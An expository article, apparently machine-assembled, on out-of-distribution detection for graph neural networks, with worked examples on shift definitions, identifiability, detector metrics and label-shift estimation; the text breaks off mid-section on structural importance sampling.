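# Out-of-distribution detection for graph neural networks under feature, label and structure shift

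## What is out-of-distribution detection on a graph?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs from outside the population that a machine-learning model's users have designated as familiar. A graph is a set of items joined by links, such as papers in a citation network, payments in a record of payments, or users of a social network. The input is usually one item together with its surroundings. A graph neural network (GNN) learns to label items from their attributes and links. Items from the familiar population are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A GNN labels both, often with high confidence. A detector flags the OOD items so that a person or a further check can handle them.

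Data can become unfamiliar in several ways. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, give the example of a biomarker that is associated with illness in one hospital but not in another, although the links between patients and symptoms stay the same. In an online shop, customers may start buying different combinations of products while the products themselves stay the same. A new community on a social network can bring both new kinds of posts and new friendships.

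### Graphs and message passing

Cora, a citation network and common benchmark, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Its adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where a citation joins two papers and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per paper, with 1,433 numbers that record the paper's words. The labels Y assign each paper to one of seven topics. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model the labels of only 20 papers per topic and had it predict the labels of others.

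A GNN combines X and A through message passing. In each round, the network mixes every node's representation (the numbers it currently holds for that node) with its neighbours' representations. For example, four papers might each have a single feature, the number of times "protein" appears in the abstract. Links join paper 1 to papers 2 and 3, and paper 3 to paper 4. If one round of message passing averages each paper's value with its neighbours' values, paper 1 moves from 1 to (1 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 4.

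| Paper | Feature | After one round | After one round, with paper 3's feature changed to 2 | After one round, without the link between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The last two columns show what happens when the data change. Paper 1's own text stays the same, but its representation falls from 4 to 2 both when a neighbour's feature changes and when a link disappears. We therefore can't tell from paper 1's new value which change occurred. We can tell from the values of papers 3 and 4, which drop in one case and not in the other.

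The graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling introduced refines this averaging. One layer computes

H′ = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W ).

Here H holds the current representations, which start as X. The identity matrix I links each node to itself, and D is a diagonal matrix that counts each node's links, including the one to itself. W contains the learned weights, and σ is a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The two factors of D^(−1/2) shrink messages to and from nodes with many links. After K rounds, a node's representation can depend on nodes up to K links away, as *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (2021) explains. With the common choice of two layers, a change in a neighbour's neighbour can therefore alter a node's prediction.

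### From logits to a decision

A GNN classifier outputs one number per class for each node, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a paper on an eighth topic still gets probabilities over the seven topics the model was trained on, and one of them may be close to 1.

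An OOD score S is a number that a detector computes for each input, and a larger S is stronger evidence that the input is OOD. A simple choice is one minus the largest softmax probability, which is 0.33 in the example above. Many graph detectors build on the energy score, which uses the logits directly. The detector flags an input as OOD when S exceeds a threshold τ and accepts it otherwise. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the decision on a node together with the part of the graph around it. In the usual treatment of images, by contrast, a detector can judge each image separately.

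A low top probability can have two causes. The paper may fall between two topics, so that even a well-informed reader would hesitate. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the data. Alternatively, the training set may contain nothing like the paper, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic and more data of the right sort would reduce it. OOD detection mainly needs to measure the epistemic kind, but softmax probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 can result from either. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes a similar distinction. It uses vacuity, meaning too little evidence, to help find OOD nodes, and dissonance, meaning evidence that points to several classes, to help find likely misclassifications.

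### The task decides what is OOD

Suppose a model is trained on users of the streaming site Twitch in one region to predict who streams mature content, and is then applied to users in another region. The new users belong to the same two classes but come from a different population. If the aim is to reject unknown classes, the detector should accept them. If the aim is to reject everything from outside the original region, it should flag them. Both answers are valid, and Cai and colleagues describe both for a graph of a known class from a new domain.

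Published tests define OOD differently. Wu and colleagues treated one regional Twitch network as ID and three others as OOD. In one of their Cora tests, they withheld some topics from training and counted papers on those topics as OOD. The plain energy score ranked OOD nodes above ID nodes about 91% of the time on Cora but only 51% of the time on Twitch, close to the 50% expected by chance. The networks differ in other ways too, so the gap is not purely an effect of the definition. Still, the gap means that a good result on unseen classes is weak evidence that a detector will detect nodes from a new region.

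Flagging an input is only one response to a shift. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates the alternatives by the data they require. The source graph is the labelled graph on which the model trains, and the target graph is the one on which it is later used. Generalisation means predicting well on the target graph without having seen it during training. Adaptation means adjusting the model to the target graph. Training-time adaptation uses both graphs together, whereas test-time adaptation starts from a trained model and has no access to the source graph.

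Two tests on the same network of arXiv papers show the difference between generalisation and detection. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested generalisation in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* by training models on papers from 2010 or earlier and measuring how far accuracy fell on papers from 2017 or later. Wu and colleagues tested detection by treating papers from before 2015 as ID and papers from after 2017 as OOD, then measuring how well a score separated the two groups. A model that gives a recent paper the right topic but does not flag it as OOD succeeds on the first test and fails on the second. The two aims can also conflict within a model. Cai and colleagues point out that ignoring changes irrelevant to the class can help prediction, but can also remove the change that a detector should pick up.

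### Single nodes, whole graphs and visible test data

Sometimes the input is an entire graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The model then pools the node representations into one representation of the molecule, which the detector scores. The atoms may all be familiar but arranged in a new way, in which case it may make no sense to ask which atoms are OOD. Pooling can also hide a small unfamiliar fragment in a large molecule that is otherwise familiar. Single nodes pose a different difficulty because ID and OOD nodes can be neighbors in the same network and pass messages to each other.

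Detection on single nodes also depends on whether the model had access to the test nodes during training. In a transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes' features and links but not their labels. Kipf and Welling used this setting on Cora, training with few labels but every paper's feature vector. In an inductive setting, the test nodes arrive after training, as new payments do in a working fraud detector.

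Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, compared the two settings on the Elliptic data set, a network of Bitcoin transactions that Weber and colleagues (2019) released in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*. It has over 200,000 transactions as nodes and 234,000 payment flows as edges. The task was to classify transactions as illicit or legitimate, and the test transactions came from later time steps than the training ones. The study measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Over ten runs with matched random seeds, a GNN called GraphSAGE averaged 0.689 in the inductive setting, but only 0.294 when the test period was visible during training.

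Maganti attributes the whole gap to the model's exposure to test-period links, but that explanation is doubtful. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes the network as 49 time steps with no edges between them, so test transactions cannot send messages to training transactions. Test data more probably influence the model through quantities it computes over all nodes at once, such as the averages in batch normalisation, which Maganti also lists as a leak. The data set is an extreme case too, because the illicit share falls from 11.6% in training to 0.3% late in the test period, after a darknet market closed. Even so, the size of the gap is a good reason not to compare results across the two settings.

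### Measuring a detector

A small example is enough to define the usual measures. Suppose a detector gives these scores to 20 ID nodes and 20 OOD nodes:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID nodes | 0 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| OOD nodes | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD node scores higher than a random ID node, with ties counting as half. Here, 20 OOD nodes and 20 ID nodes form 400 pairs. Each of the 15 OOD nodes with a score of 4 scores higher than 19 ID nodes, each of the four with a score of 2 scores higher than 12, and the one with a score of 0 scores higher than none. The OOD node therefore scores higher in 285 + 48 = 333 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 83%. Random scores would give 50%.

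AUROC needs no threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, gives the error rate at a particular threshold, and the literature contains two versions of it:

- **OOD items accepted when the detector keeps 95% of ID items.** Keeping 19 of the 20 ID nodes means flagging only scores above 3. The detector then accepts five of the 20 OOD nodes, so FPR95 is 25%.
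- **ID items flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD items.** Catching 19 of the 20 OOD nodes means flagging every score above 1. The detector then also flags eight of the 20 ID nodes, so FPR95 is 40%.

In both versions, lower is better and random scores give about 95%. But the same detector can look much better under one version than the other, so an FPR95 figure means little unless the reader knows which version it uses. Wu et al. and Cai et al. both report the share of OOD items accepted.

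A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. In another test, Wu and colleagues used the original Cora network as ID and a version with randomly generated links as OOD. Their detector, GNNSafe, which spreads energy scores along the links, had an AUROC of 87.5%, but at the threshold that kept 95% of ID nodes, it accepted 73% of the OOD nodes.

### Homophily and artificial graphs

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. Papers mostly cite papers on the same topic, so averaging over neighbours tends to make a paper's topic clearer. In the Elliptic network, by contrast, Maganti finds illicit transactions surrounded by legitimate ones, so averaging makes them look legitimate. Homophily describes whether linked nodes share a class, not whether they are ID or OOD. A link between two papers on different known topics lowers a network's homophily, even though both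 papers are ID.

Real networks seldom change in one respect at a time, so researchers also test detectors on artificial graphs. A contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) assigns each node a class, then draws edges and node features at random according to those classes. Cai and colleagues use one with 1,200 nodes in three equal classes and an average of 12 neighbours per node. A parameter h sets the expected share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class. At h = 2/3, a node has on average eight neighbours from its own class and four from the others, so the link probability is about 2% for two nodes of the same class and 0.5% for two of different classes. At h = 1/6, the averages are two and ten. When h is close to 1/3, class has no effect on which nodes are linked. The experimenter can change the features of chosen nodes without altering any edges, or rewire edges without altering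 any features, and then check whether the detector's scores identify the changed nodes.

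## What are feature, label and structure shift, and when can they be told apart?

In a real network, unlike an artificial one, researchers have to work out what changed, usually without labels for the new data. Papers also use "feature shift", "label shift" and "structure shift" in conflicting ways, because they use different ways of splitting up P(X, A, Y), the joint distribution of a graph's features, links and labels.

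### Definitions that start from the labels

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, assume that each node first receives a class, and that the classes then determine how likely different features and links are. They write this model as X ← Y → A. It gives

P(X, A, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y) · P(A|Y).

Any of the three factors can differ between the source graph and the target graph:

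- **Label shift** is a change in P(Y), the proportions of the classes.
- **Feature shift** is a change in P(X|Y), the features typical of each class.
- **Conditional structure shift** is a change in P(A|Y), the way nodes connect given their classes.

The paper also uses "structure shift" for any change in P(A, Y). Because P(A, Y) = P(A|Y) · P(Y), a change in class proportions alone is a structure shift in that sense.

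The model assumes that features have no effect on links once the classes are known, so the last factor, which in general is P(A|X, Y), becomes P(A|Y). Citation networks probably violate this assumption, since two papers on the same topic are more likely to cite each other if they share rare technical terms. Liu, Zou and colleagues also treat the nodes' features as independent draws given their classes, and their main theorem treats links the same way. P(A|Y) then reduces to a small table of link probabilities, one for each pair of classes, as in a CSBM.

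Conditional structure shift alone can make a GNN misclassify many nodes. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists want to separate the particles of the main collision from those of other collisions that happen at the same time. If the number of other collisions changes, a source particle and a target particle can have identical neighbourhoods but belong to different classes. Liu, Zou and colleagues cite a result for CSBM graphs in which this happens even though class proportions and feature distributions stay the same. A GNN that uses the same encoder (the part that turns a node and its surroundings into a representation) on both graphs then misclassifies at least 25% of target nodes. If the encoder can differ between the graphs, the error can approach zero as the graphs grow.

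### Definitions that start from the inputs

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark for prediction under shift, split the joint distribution the other way round:

P(X, A, Y) = P(X, A) · P(Y|X, A).

A covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs, P(X, A), but not P(Y|X, A), and a concept shift does the reverse. In the benchmark paper, X stands for both the features and the links, so its P(X) can change when only the links change.

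One of its data sets turns coloured handwritten digits into graphs. For a covariate shift, the test digits have colours absent from training. For a concept shift, the colours stay the same but are paired with different digits. For example, a colour might accompany one digit 90% of the time in training and another digit in the test. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that this second shift is never purely a concept shift, because tying a colour to a digit also ties it to the digit's shape, which changes the distribution of inputs. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) adds that the two shifts can be properly separated only in synthetic graphs or in real graphs with artificial features added.

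The term "concept shift" is ambiguous in another way, because Zhang and colleagues apply it to a change in either P(Y|A, X) or P(A, X|Y). When only the class proportions change, P(A, X|Y) stays the same but P(Y|A, X) generally does not, so label shift is a concept shift by the first criterion but not by the second.

Detection papers often start from the inputs too, but treat features and links separately. Wang and colleagues, whose detector also separates the two, define a feature shift as one that changes P(X), P(Y|X) and the dependence between features and links, but not P(Y|A). A structure shift changes P(A), P(Y|A) and the same dependence, but not P(Y|X). A joint shift changes P(X), P(A) and the dependence between them. All three also change P(Y|A, X). This definition of feature shift is strict. If a word becomes more common but remains equally informative about the topic, P(Y|X) stays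 the same, so the change is not a feature shift.

In *Graph Structure Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2024) use less strict definitions. They define feature shift as a change in P(X) with P(A) fixed, and structure shift as a change in P(A) or in the dependence between X and A. In their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from any change in the joint distribution of graphs and labels, so they don't have to choose between such definitions. They note that features and links may change separately or together.

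### One change with several names

Suppose a citation network covers two topics, y = 1 and y = 0, in equal numbers. The only feature x records whether a paper's abstract contains the word "protein". The word appears in 80% of papers on topic 1 and 20% of papers on topic 0, so P(x=1) = 0.5. Two papers share a link with probability 0.02 if they have the same topic and 0.005 if they don't. When topic 1 has share π, the expected density, meaning the fraction of all pairs that have a link, is

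0.02 · [π² + (1 − π)²] + 0.005 · 2π(1 − π).

When the two topics have equal shares of the papers, the density is 0.0125. If topic 1 grows to 70% of the papers while authors on each topic write and cite as before, the word becomes more common, with P(x=1) = 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.62. A paper containing the word is also more likely to be on topic 1, with P(y=1|x=1) rising from 0.80 to 0.90. The density rises to 0.0137.

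| Definition | Name for this change |
|---|---|
| Liu, Zou and colleagues | Label shift, and therefore structure shift, but not feature shift |
| Gui and colleagues | Covariate shift and concept shift together |
| Wang and colleagues | Joint shift |
| Li, Gui and colleagues | Structure shift |

One experiment on "structure shift" may therefore rewire links at random, while another changes only how many papers each topic has. The label-first definitions are the most useful for diagnosis, because each covers one mechanism that can change while the others stay the same.

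### Label shift is not the arrival of new classes

Label shift changes how common the known classes are. If the target graph contains a class that was absent from training, the set of possible labels changes as well. Wang and colleagues define this case as "semantic shift" but call their test of it "label shift" in the same paper. In the Cora version, the ID data are 904 papers from three topics and the OOD data are 986 papers from three others.

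If topic 1 has merely become more common, every paper still has a correct label among the known ones, and a classifier can give topic 1 more weight. If a paper is on a new topic, none of the known labels is correct, so the classifier should abstain. Methods for correcting label shift don't work for a new class either, because they use the ratio of a class's target share to its source share, which is undefined when the source share is zero. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) excludes this case by assuming that every class has a positive share in the source.

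### What an unlabelled target graph leaves open

An unlabelled target graph provides information about P(X, A) but not directly about Y. This is often enough to show that something has changed. For example, if we expect 500 of 1,000 target papers to contain "protein" and 620 do, chance is not a plausible explanation, because the standard deviation is only about 16. Working out what changed is harder. A quantity is identifiable if the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the available kind would allow only one value for it.

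The frequency of 0.62 does not identify the change. It fits all of the following explanations:

| What stays fixed | Share of topic 1 | Topic 1 papers with the word | Topic 0 papers with the word | Chance that a paper without the word is on topic 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word use within topics (label shift) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Topic shares (feature shift) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
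| Topic given the word (covariate shift) | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

More target papers would make the figure of 0.62 more precise but would not show which row's explanation is correct. The choice matters because the right prediction for the same paper depends on the explanation, as the last column shows.

In the target, it might even be that every paper with the word is on topic 1 and every paper without it is on topic 0, or the reverse. A classifier that relies on the word would always be right in the first case and always wrong in the second. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) makes the general point that unlabelled target data cannot identify a classifier's performance if features and labels can shift together without restriction.

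Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine a unique P(Y|X) in the target. Therefore, no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. In their example, the inputs of each of two classes follow a bell curve, and the proportions of the two classes in the mixture change. Covariate shift and label shift can both produce the new mixture but imply different error rates, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one will be wrong under the other.

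### What the links add

If P(A|Y) is fixed, link density can also distinguish label shift from feature shift. Label shift raises the density to 0.0137, while feature shift alone leaves it at 0.0125. In a network of 1,000 papers, that is about 6,840 links versus 6,240, and the difference of 600 is well above the random variation, which is on the order of 100 links.

A density of 0.0137 doesn't show which topic grew, because the formula treats the two topics alike and a 30% share for topic 1 gives the same density as a 70% share. To tell, we need the features and some assumption about how they relate to the topics. The density also doesn't rule out a feature shift on top of the label shift. With a share of 70%, word rates of 0.74 and 0.34 give P(x=1) = 0.62, as do rates of 0.80 and 0.20.

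If P(A|Y) can also change, the density no longer distinguishes even the original two explanations. With equal topic shares, the density rises to 0.0137 if the link probability within topics rises from 0.02 to 0.0224. If one topic's share rises to 70%, the density stays at 0.0125 if that probability falls to about 0.018, so an unchanged density is no evidence against label shift.

Properties of the graph other than its density can sometimes reduce the ambiguity. In a network of 1,000 papers where 70% are on topic 1 and the link probabilities are the original ones, papers on topic 1 have about 15.5 links on average and those on topic 0 about 9.5. With equal shares and more links within topics, the density is the same, but both groups average 13.7 links.

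Stochastic block models generate links as a CSBM does but have no features. *Parameter identifiability in a class of random graph mixture models* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2010) proves that the parameters of a broad family of these models are identifiable. *Variational Bayesian Inference and Complexity Control for Stochastic Block Models* (2009) states the result for the basic model: outside a negligible set of parameter values, two settings that produce the same distribution of graphs differ only in the order of the classes. In principle, the links alone determine the class shares and the link probabilities, but not which group is topic 1.

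Some proofs need further conditions. The proof in *Consistency of maximum-likelihood and variational estimators in the Stochastic Block Model* (2011) assumes that no two classes have the same expected number of links per member, and *Bridging Maximum Likelihood and Optimal Transport for Efficient Inference and Model Selection* (2026) repeats this condition. The example's source graph doesn't meet it, because papers on each topic average 12.5 links. The 2011 paper refers to a separate result for classes of equal size with one link probability within classes and another between them.

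If the network is large enough and its groups are distinct enough, we could recover the groups from the links and count how often "protein" appears in each. That would also identify P(X|Y), up to the same swap of topic names. With a few labels, or the assumption that the word is still more common in topic 1, we could tell which group is which.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption of a block model. Groups in a citation network may reflect research institutes, languages or decades instead of topics. Older papers also have more citations than newer ones on the same topic, and a two-class block model can represent this only as a difference between classes. Links help identify the shift only to the extent that the groups they form match the labels of interest.

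### Assumptions that restore identification

The most common assumption is that P(X|Y) is fixed. In the example, we can then solve 0.62 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) to get π = 0.7. The equation has a unique solution because the word is more common in one topic than in the other. Garg, Wu and colleagues show that, in general, the classes' feature distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Suppose the word appeared in 50% of a third topic's papers. A target graph containing only that topic would have the same word frequency as one split evenly between the first two, so we could not determine the three topics' shares from this word alone.

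P(X|Y) changes whenever authors on the same topic start to use different words, or a hospital measures the same disease with different equipment. This change usually can't be detected with one yes-or-no feature and two classes, but it sometimes can with more features. Suppose a second word appears in 60% of papers on topic 1 and 40% of those on topic 0. If topic 1's estimated share of target papers is 70%, the word should appear in 54% of them under label shift alone. An actual figure of 45% would rule out that explanation. A figure of 54% would support it, but some combinations of feature and label shift would produce the same figure.

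In practice, features are too numerous for such equations, so methods replace them with a classifier's predictions. The confusion matrix records how often each combination of true class and predicted class occurs in the source. If this matrix is invertible, the distribution of predictions on the target determines the target's class shares. It is not invertible if, for example, the classifier never predicts some class or treats two classes alike.

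The method requires the classifier to make each kind of error at the same rate within each class in both graphs. A GNN's error rates can differ between the graphs even when P(X|Y) and P(A|Y) are both fixed. In the source graph, 80% of a topic 0 paper's links lead to other topic 0 papers. When topic 1 grows to 70% of papers, only 63% do, because there are fewer topic 0 papers to cite. The expected share of the paper's neighbours that contain "protein" rises from 32% to 42%. Message passing therefore gives topic 0 papers different representations, and the source confusion matrix may no longer apply. A classifier that uses only each paper's own words avoids this problem but loses the information in the links. The main theorem of Liu, Zou and colleagues also connects changes in neighbours to changes in representations. For one layer of message passing, its conditions for keeping each class's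 representations aligned include matching both the number of neighbours and the mix of classes among them.

Other results assume something weaker than a fixed P(X|Y). Chen and colleagues allow the labels and a few features to shift together, if the distribution of the remaining features given the shifted ones stays fixed. Their example is a company that starts losing customers at a higher rate in some states and a lower rate in others, while the distribution of other customer characteristics stays the same given the state and whether the customer left. The target is identifiable if the stable features satisfy a linear independence condition, which rules out cases where more than half of the features may shift. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the feature distributions of all classes change by a common factor from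 a restricted family. It also requires linear independence, and every known class must be present in the target. Neither result covers links between items.

All of these methods also assume that the target contains no unseen classes. Suppose that 24% of target papers belong to a new topic in which every abstract contains "protein", and the two old topics share the rest equally. The word's frequency is again 0.76 · 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62. A method that assumes two topics would estimate that topic 1 has grown to 70% of papers, when it has fallen to 38%. The density may not reveal the mistake, because the source contains no information about how the new topic's papers connect. If the new papers link to each other with probability 0.081 and to other papers with probability 0.005, the density is 0.0137, the value expected under label shift.

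Labeling some nodes in the target graph is the most direct way to tell the shifts apart. With 100 randomly chosen papers, the standard error of a topic's share is about five percentage points, enough to tell 50% from 70% in most cases. The same sample is much weaker evidence about features and structure. If 70% of papers are on the other topic, only about 30 in the sample are on topic 0, too few to distinguish word rates of 20% and 34% with confidence. The sample's 4,950 pairs of papers contain fewer than 70 links. Rare classes need far more labels. At the illicit share of 0.3% in the late Elliptic data, 1,000 random labels would include about three illicit transactions. The labeled cases must also be a random sample, not just those investigators already find suspicious.

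There is little reason to expect only one factor to change in real data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled 74 pairs of source and target graphs from five collections in *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation*. In four collections, covering citations, blogs and gamers' friendships, the features, links and class proportions all differ between graphs, to varying degrees. The fifth contains airport networks, which have no node features and differ mainly in their links. A method that assumes pure label shift therefore needs evidence for that assumption in each application.

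### From a changed population to a single OOD node

Identifiability concerns whole populations, but a detector usually has to classify individual nodes, and its training data may include nothing from the target. A shift that is obvious in the population can be almost undetectable from any one node. In the example, papers with and without "protein" are both common in the source. If a detector uses only this word and gives papers containing it the higher score, its AUROC for telling target papers from source papers is 56%. If topic 1 had instead shrunk to 30%, the same score would have an AUROC of 44%. The source data don't show which topic will grow, so whichever papers get the higher score, the AUROC could fall below 50%.

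*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves general results of this kind. It defines detection as learnable if some training procedure approaches the best performance available to its class of detectors as the amount of ID data grows. The same procedure must work for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given family. If the family contains all possible pairs, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial class of detectors, whether performance is measured by AUROC or expected error.

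When the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data overlap, some inputs could come from either. Accepting such an input risks missing an OOD item, and flagging it risks a false alarm. The best compromise depends on how common OOD items are and where they fall, which can't be learned from ID training data alone.

Detection can be unlearnable even if the two distributions never overlap. The theorem for AUROC applies to classes of detectors that are flexible enough and have a finite VC dimension d. Here, d is the largest number of comparisons between two inputs that the class can divide in every possible way. Detection is unlearnable for such a class once there are at least (28d + 14) · log(14d + 7) possible inputs. For d = 1,000,000, that is about 460 million inputs. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to exceed this, since they allow more than a billion combinations.

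*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. Without overlap, detection can be impossible even when the detector is unrestricted and the required sample size is allowed to vary between distributions. Any finite training sample leaves gaps between its points, and infinitely many distributions fit the sample. A given gap is in-distribution under some of them and OOD under others.

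Their positive results depend on ruling out such cases. If OOD inputs always lie more than a known distance τ from the ID distribution, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. Detection is also learnable when the distributions do not overlap and one of them has a smooth enough density. Fang and colleagues also find that, with finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can come close to the lowest possible errors on ID and OOD data at once.

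These theorems assume that inputs are drawn independently, but linked nodes depend on each other. The impossibility results still apply to any family of graphs that includes graphs without links, but the guarantees do not automatically extend to nodes that exchange messages.

The theorems still suggest which shifts a node-level detector could catch. A new topic with its own vocabulary may lie far enough from the known topics to be detected. Under pure label shift, no target paper lies that far away, because the source could also have produced it. A node's neighbourhood helps somewhat, since it is a small sample of the population and its mix of words changes with the topic shares. The whole target graph is a much larger sample, so label shift is better measured across the graph than node by node.

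## How can a change in class proportions be estimated without labels?

The simplest way to estimate how common a topic is in an unlabelled graph is to run a classifier and count its predictions. The count is biased whenever the classifier's errors don't cancel. Suppose 30% of source papers are on topic 1, and a GNN labels 90% of them correctly but also assigns 20% of other papers to topic 1. It predicts topic 1 for 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.7 = 41% of source papers. If it predicts topic 1 for 55% of target papers, the topic's share has probably grown, but it is unlikely to be 55%.

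### Correcting the count

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the classifier's error rates on labelled source data to correct the count. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, and S and T for source and target. If the classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate within each class in both graphs, then

P_T(Ŷ=i) = Σ_j P_S(Ŷ=i | Y=j) · P_T(Y=j) = Σ_j P_S(Ŷ=i, Y=j) · w_j,

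where w_j = P_T(Y=j) / P_S(Y=j) is the ratio of class j's target share to its source share. In matrix form this is μ = Cw. The vector μ holds the predicted class shares in the target, and C is the source confusion matrix. Only w is unknown. In the example,

- 0.55 = 0.27 · w₁ + 0.14 · w₀
- 0.45 = 0.03 · w₁ + 0.56 · w₀

The solution is w₁ = 1.67 and w₀ = 0.71, so topic 1's target share is 0.3 · 1.67 = 0.5. A shortcut for two classes is to subtract the false-positive rate from the predicted share and divide by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, which gives (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5.

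The correction is also called adjusted counting, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge a 1966 forerunner in epidemiology. It works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier, as long as C is invertible. The error rates should come from labelled nodes not used to train the classifier, since a classifier usually does better on its training nodes.

Liu, Zou and colleagues state two conditions for a GNN. Its final representations must have the same distribution within each class in both graphs and be independent of each other given the labels. The equation for expected class shares needs only the first condition. But linked nodes exchange messages, so their errors tend to coincide, and the estimate is noisier than it would be with the same number of independent nodes.

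### Weak classifiers and rare classes

In the example, the correction divides by 0.7, so any error in the predicted share grows by a factor of 1.4. With 1,000 independent target papers, the standard error of the estimated share is about 2 percentage points. If the classifier had a true-positive rate of 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.45, the correction would divide by 0.1 and the standard error would be about 16 points, so the estimate could easily be negative or above 100%.

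A common remedy is to replace the exact solution with constrained least squares:

minimise ‖Ĉw − μ̂‖² subject to w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j · P_S(Y=j) = 1.

The hats mark estimates from finite samples. The constraints ensure that the result is a valid set of class shares, but not that it is accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues add a penalty proportional to ‖w − 1‖, which pulls every ratio towards 1, the value for no label shift, and so biases the estimate towards too little shift. They found the penalty especially important early in training, when the classifier gives similar probabilities to all classes. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) proposed such a penalty for small samples in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*. In their image experiments, the resulting classifiers improved most on earlier methods when samples were small or shifts were large.

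Rare classes make the estimated ratios unstable even with a perfect classifier. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the ratios by a quantity proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the rarest class's share of the source data.

Some variants use the predicted probabilities instead of only the top class. One builds a "soft" confusion matrix by averaging the probability vectors within each true class. Another, which Garg, Wu and colleagues describe, chooses the class ratios by maximum likelihood. It treats the classifier's probabilities as if they were the true P(Y|X) in the source, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

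### When message passing changes the error rates

Suppose that topic 1's target share is still 50%, but its papers now have more links to other topics. Message passing makes these papers look less typical of topic 1, and the true-positive rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The GNN then predicts topic 1 for 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 45% of target papers. The correction still uses the source rates, so it gives (0.45 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 0.36. This estimate is off by 14 points, compared with 5 points for the uncorrected count.

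The predicted shares don't reveal the problem, because a true share of 36% with unchanged error rates would also produce a predicted share of 45%. Lipton and colleagues use their method to test for label shift by checking whether the predicted shares differ between source and target. On a graph, changed links can make this test positive even if the class proportions are the same.

Under label shift, making the GNN's representations alike in the two graphs before estimating class proportions can do harm. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Source and Target Domains via Link Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Graphs*, generated two CSBM graphs with identical link probabilities and slightly different features. The ratio of class A to class B was 3:1 in the source and 1:3 in the target. They then trained a GNN to make the overall distributions of representations indistinguishable.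 In their plots, target nodes of each class lay where source nodes of the other class had been. If the overall distributions match exactly, so do the predicted shares, and the confusion-matrix method will detect no label shift. Here it would put class A at 75% of the target when the true figure is 25%.

### Weighting labelled nodes by their location

Sometimes the error rates differ because the target nodes come from a particular part of the graph. For example, a pollster might know the opinions of users from across a social network and want to estimate how common an opinion is in one community. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, argue that it is then unrealistic to assume that nodes of each class look the same in both samples. They instead assume a covariate shift, in which the label distribution P(Y|v) of a given node v is fixed and only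 the chance of sampling each node changes.

Their method, structural importance sampling, gives more weight to labelled nodes near the target nodes:

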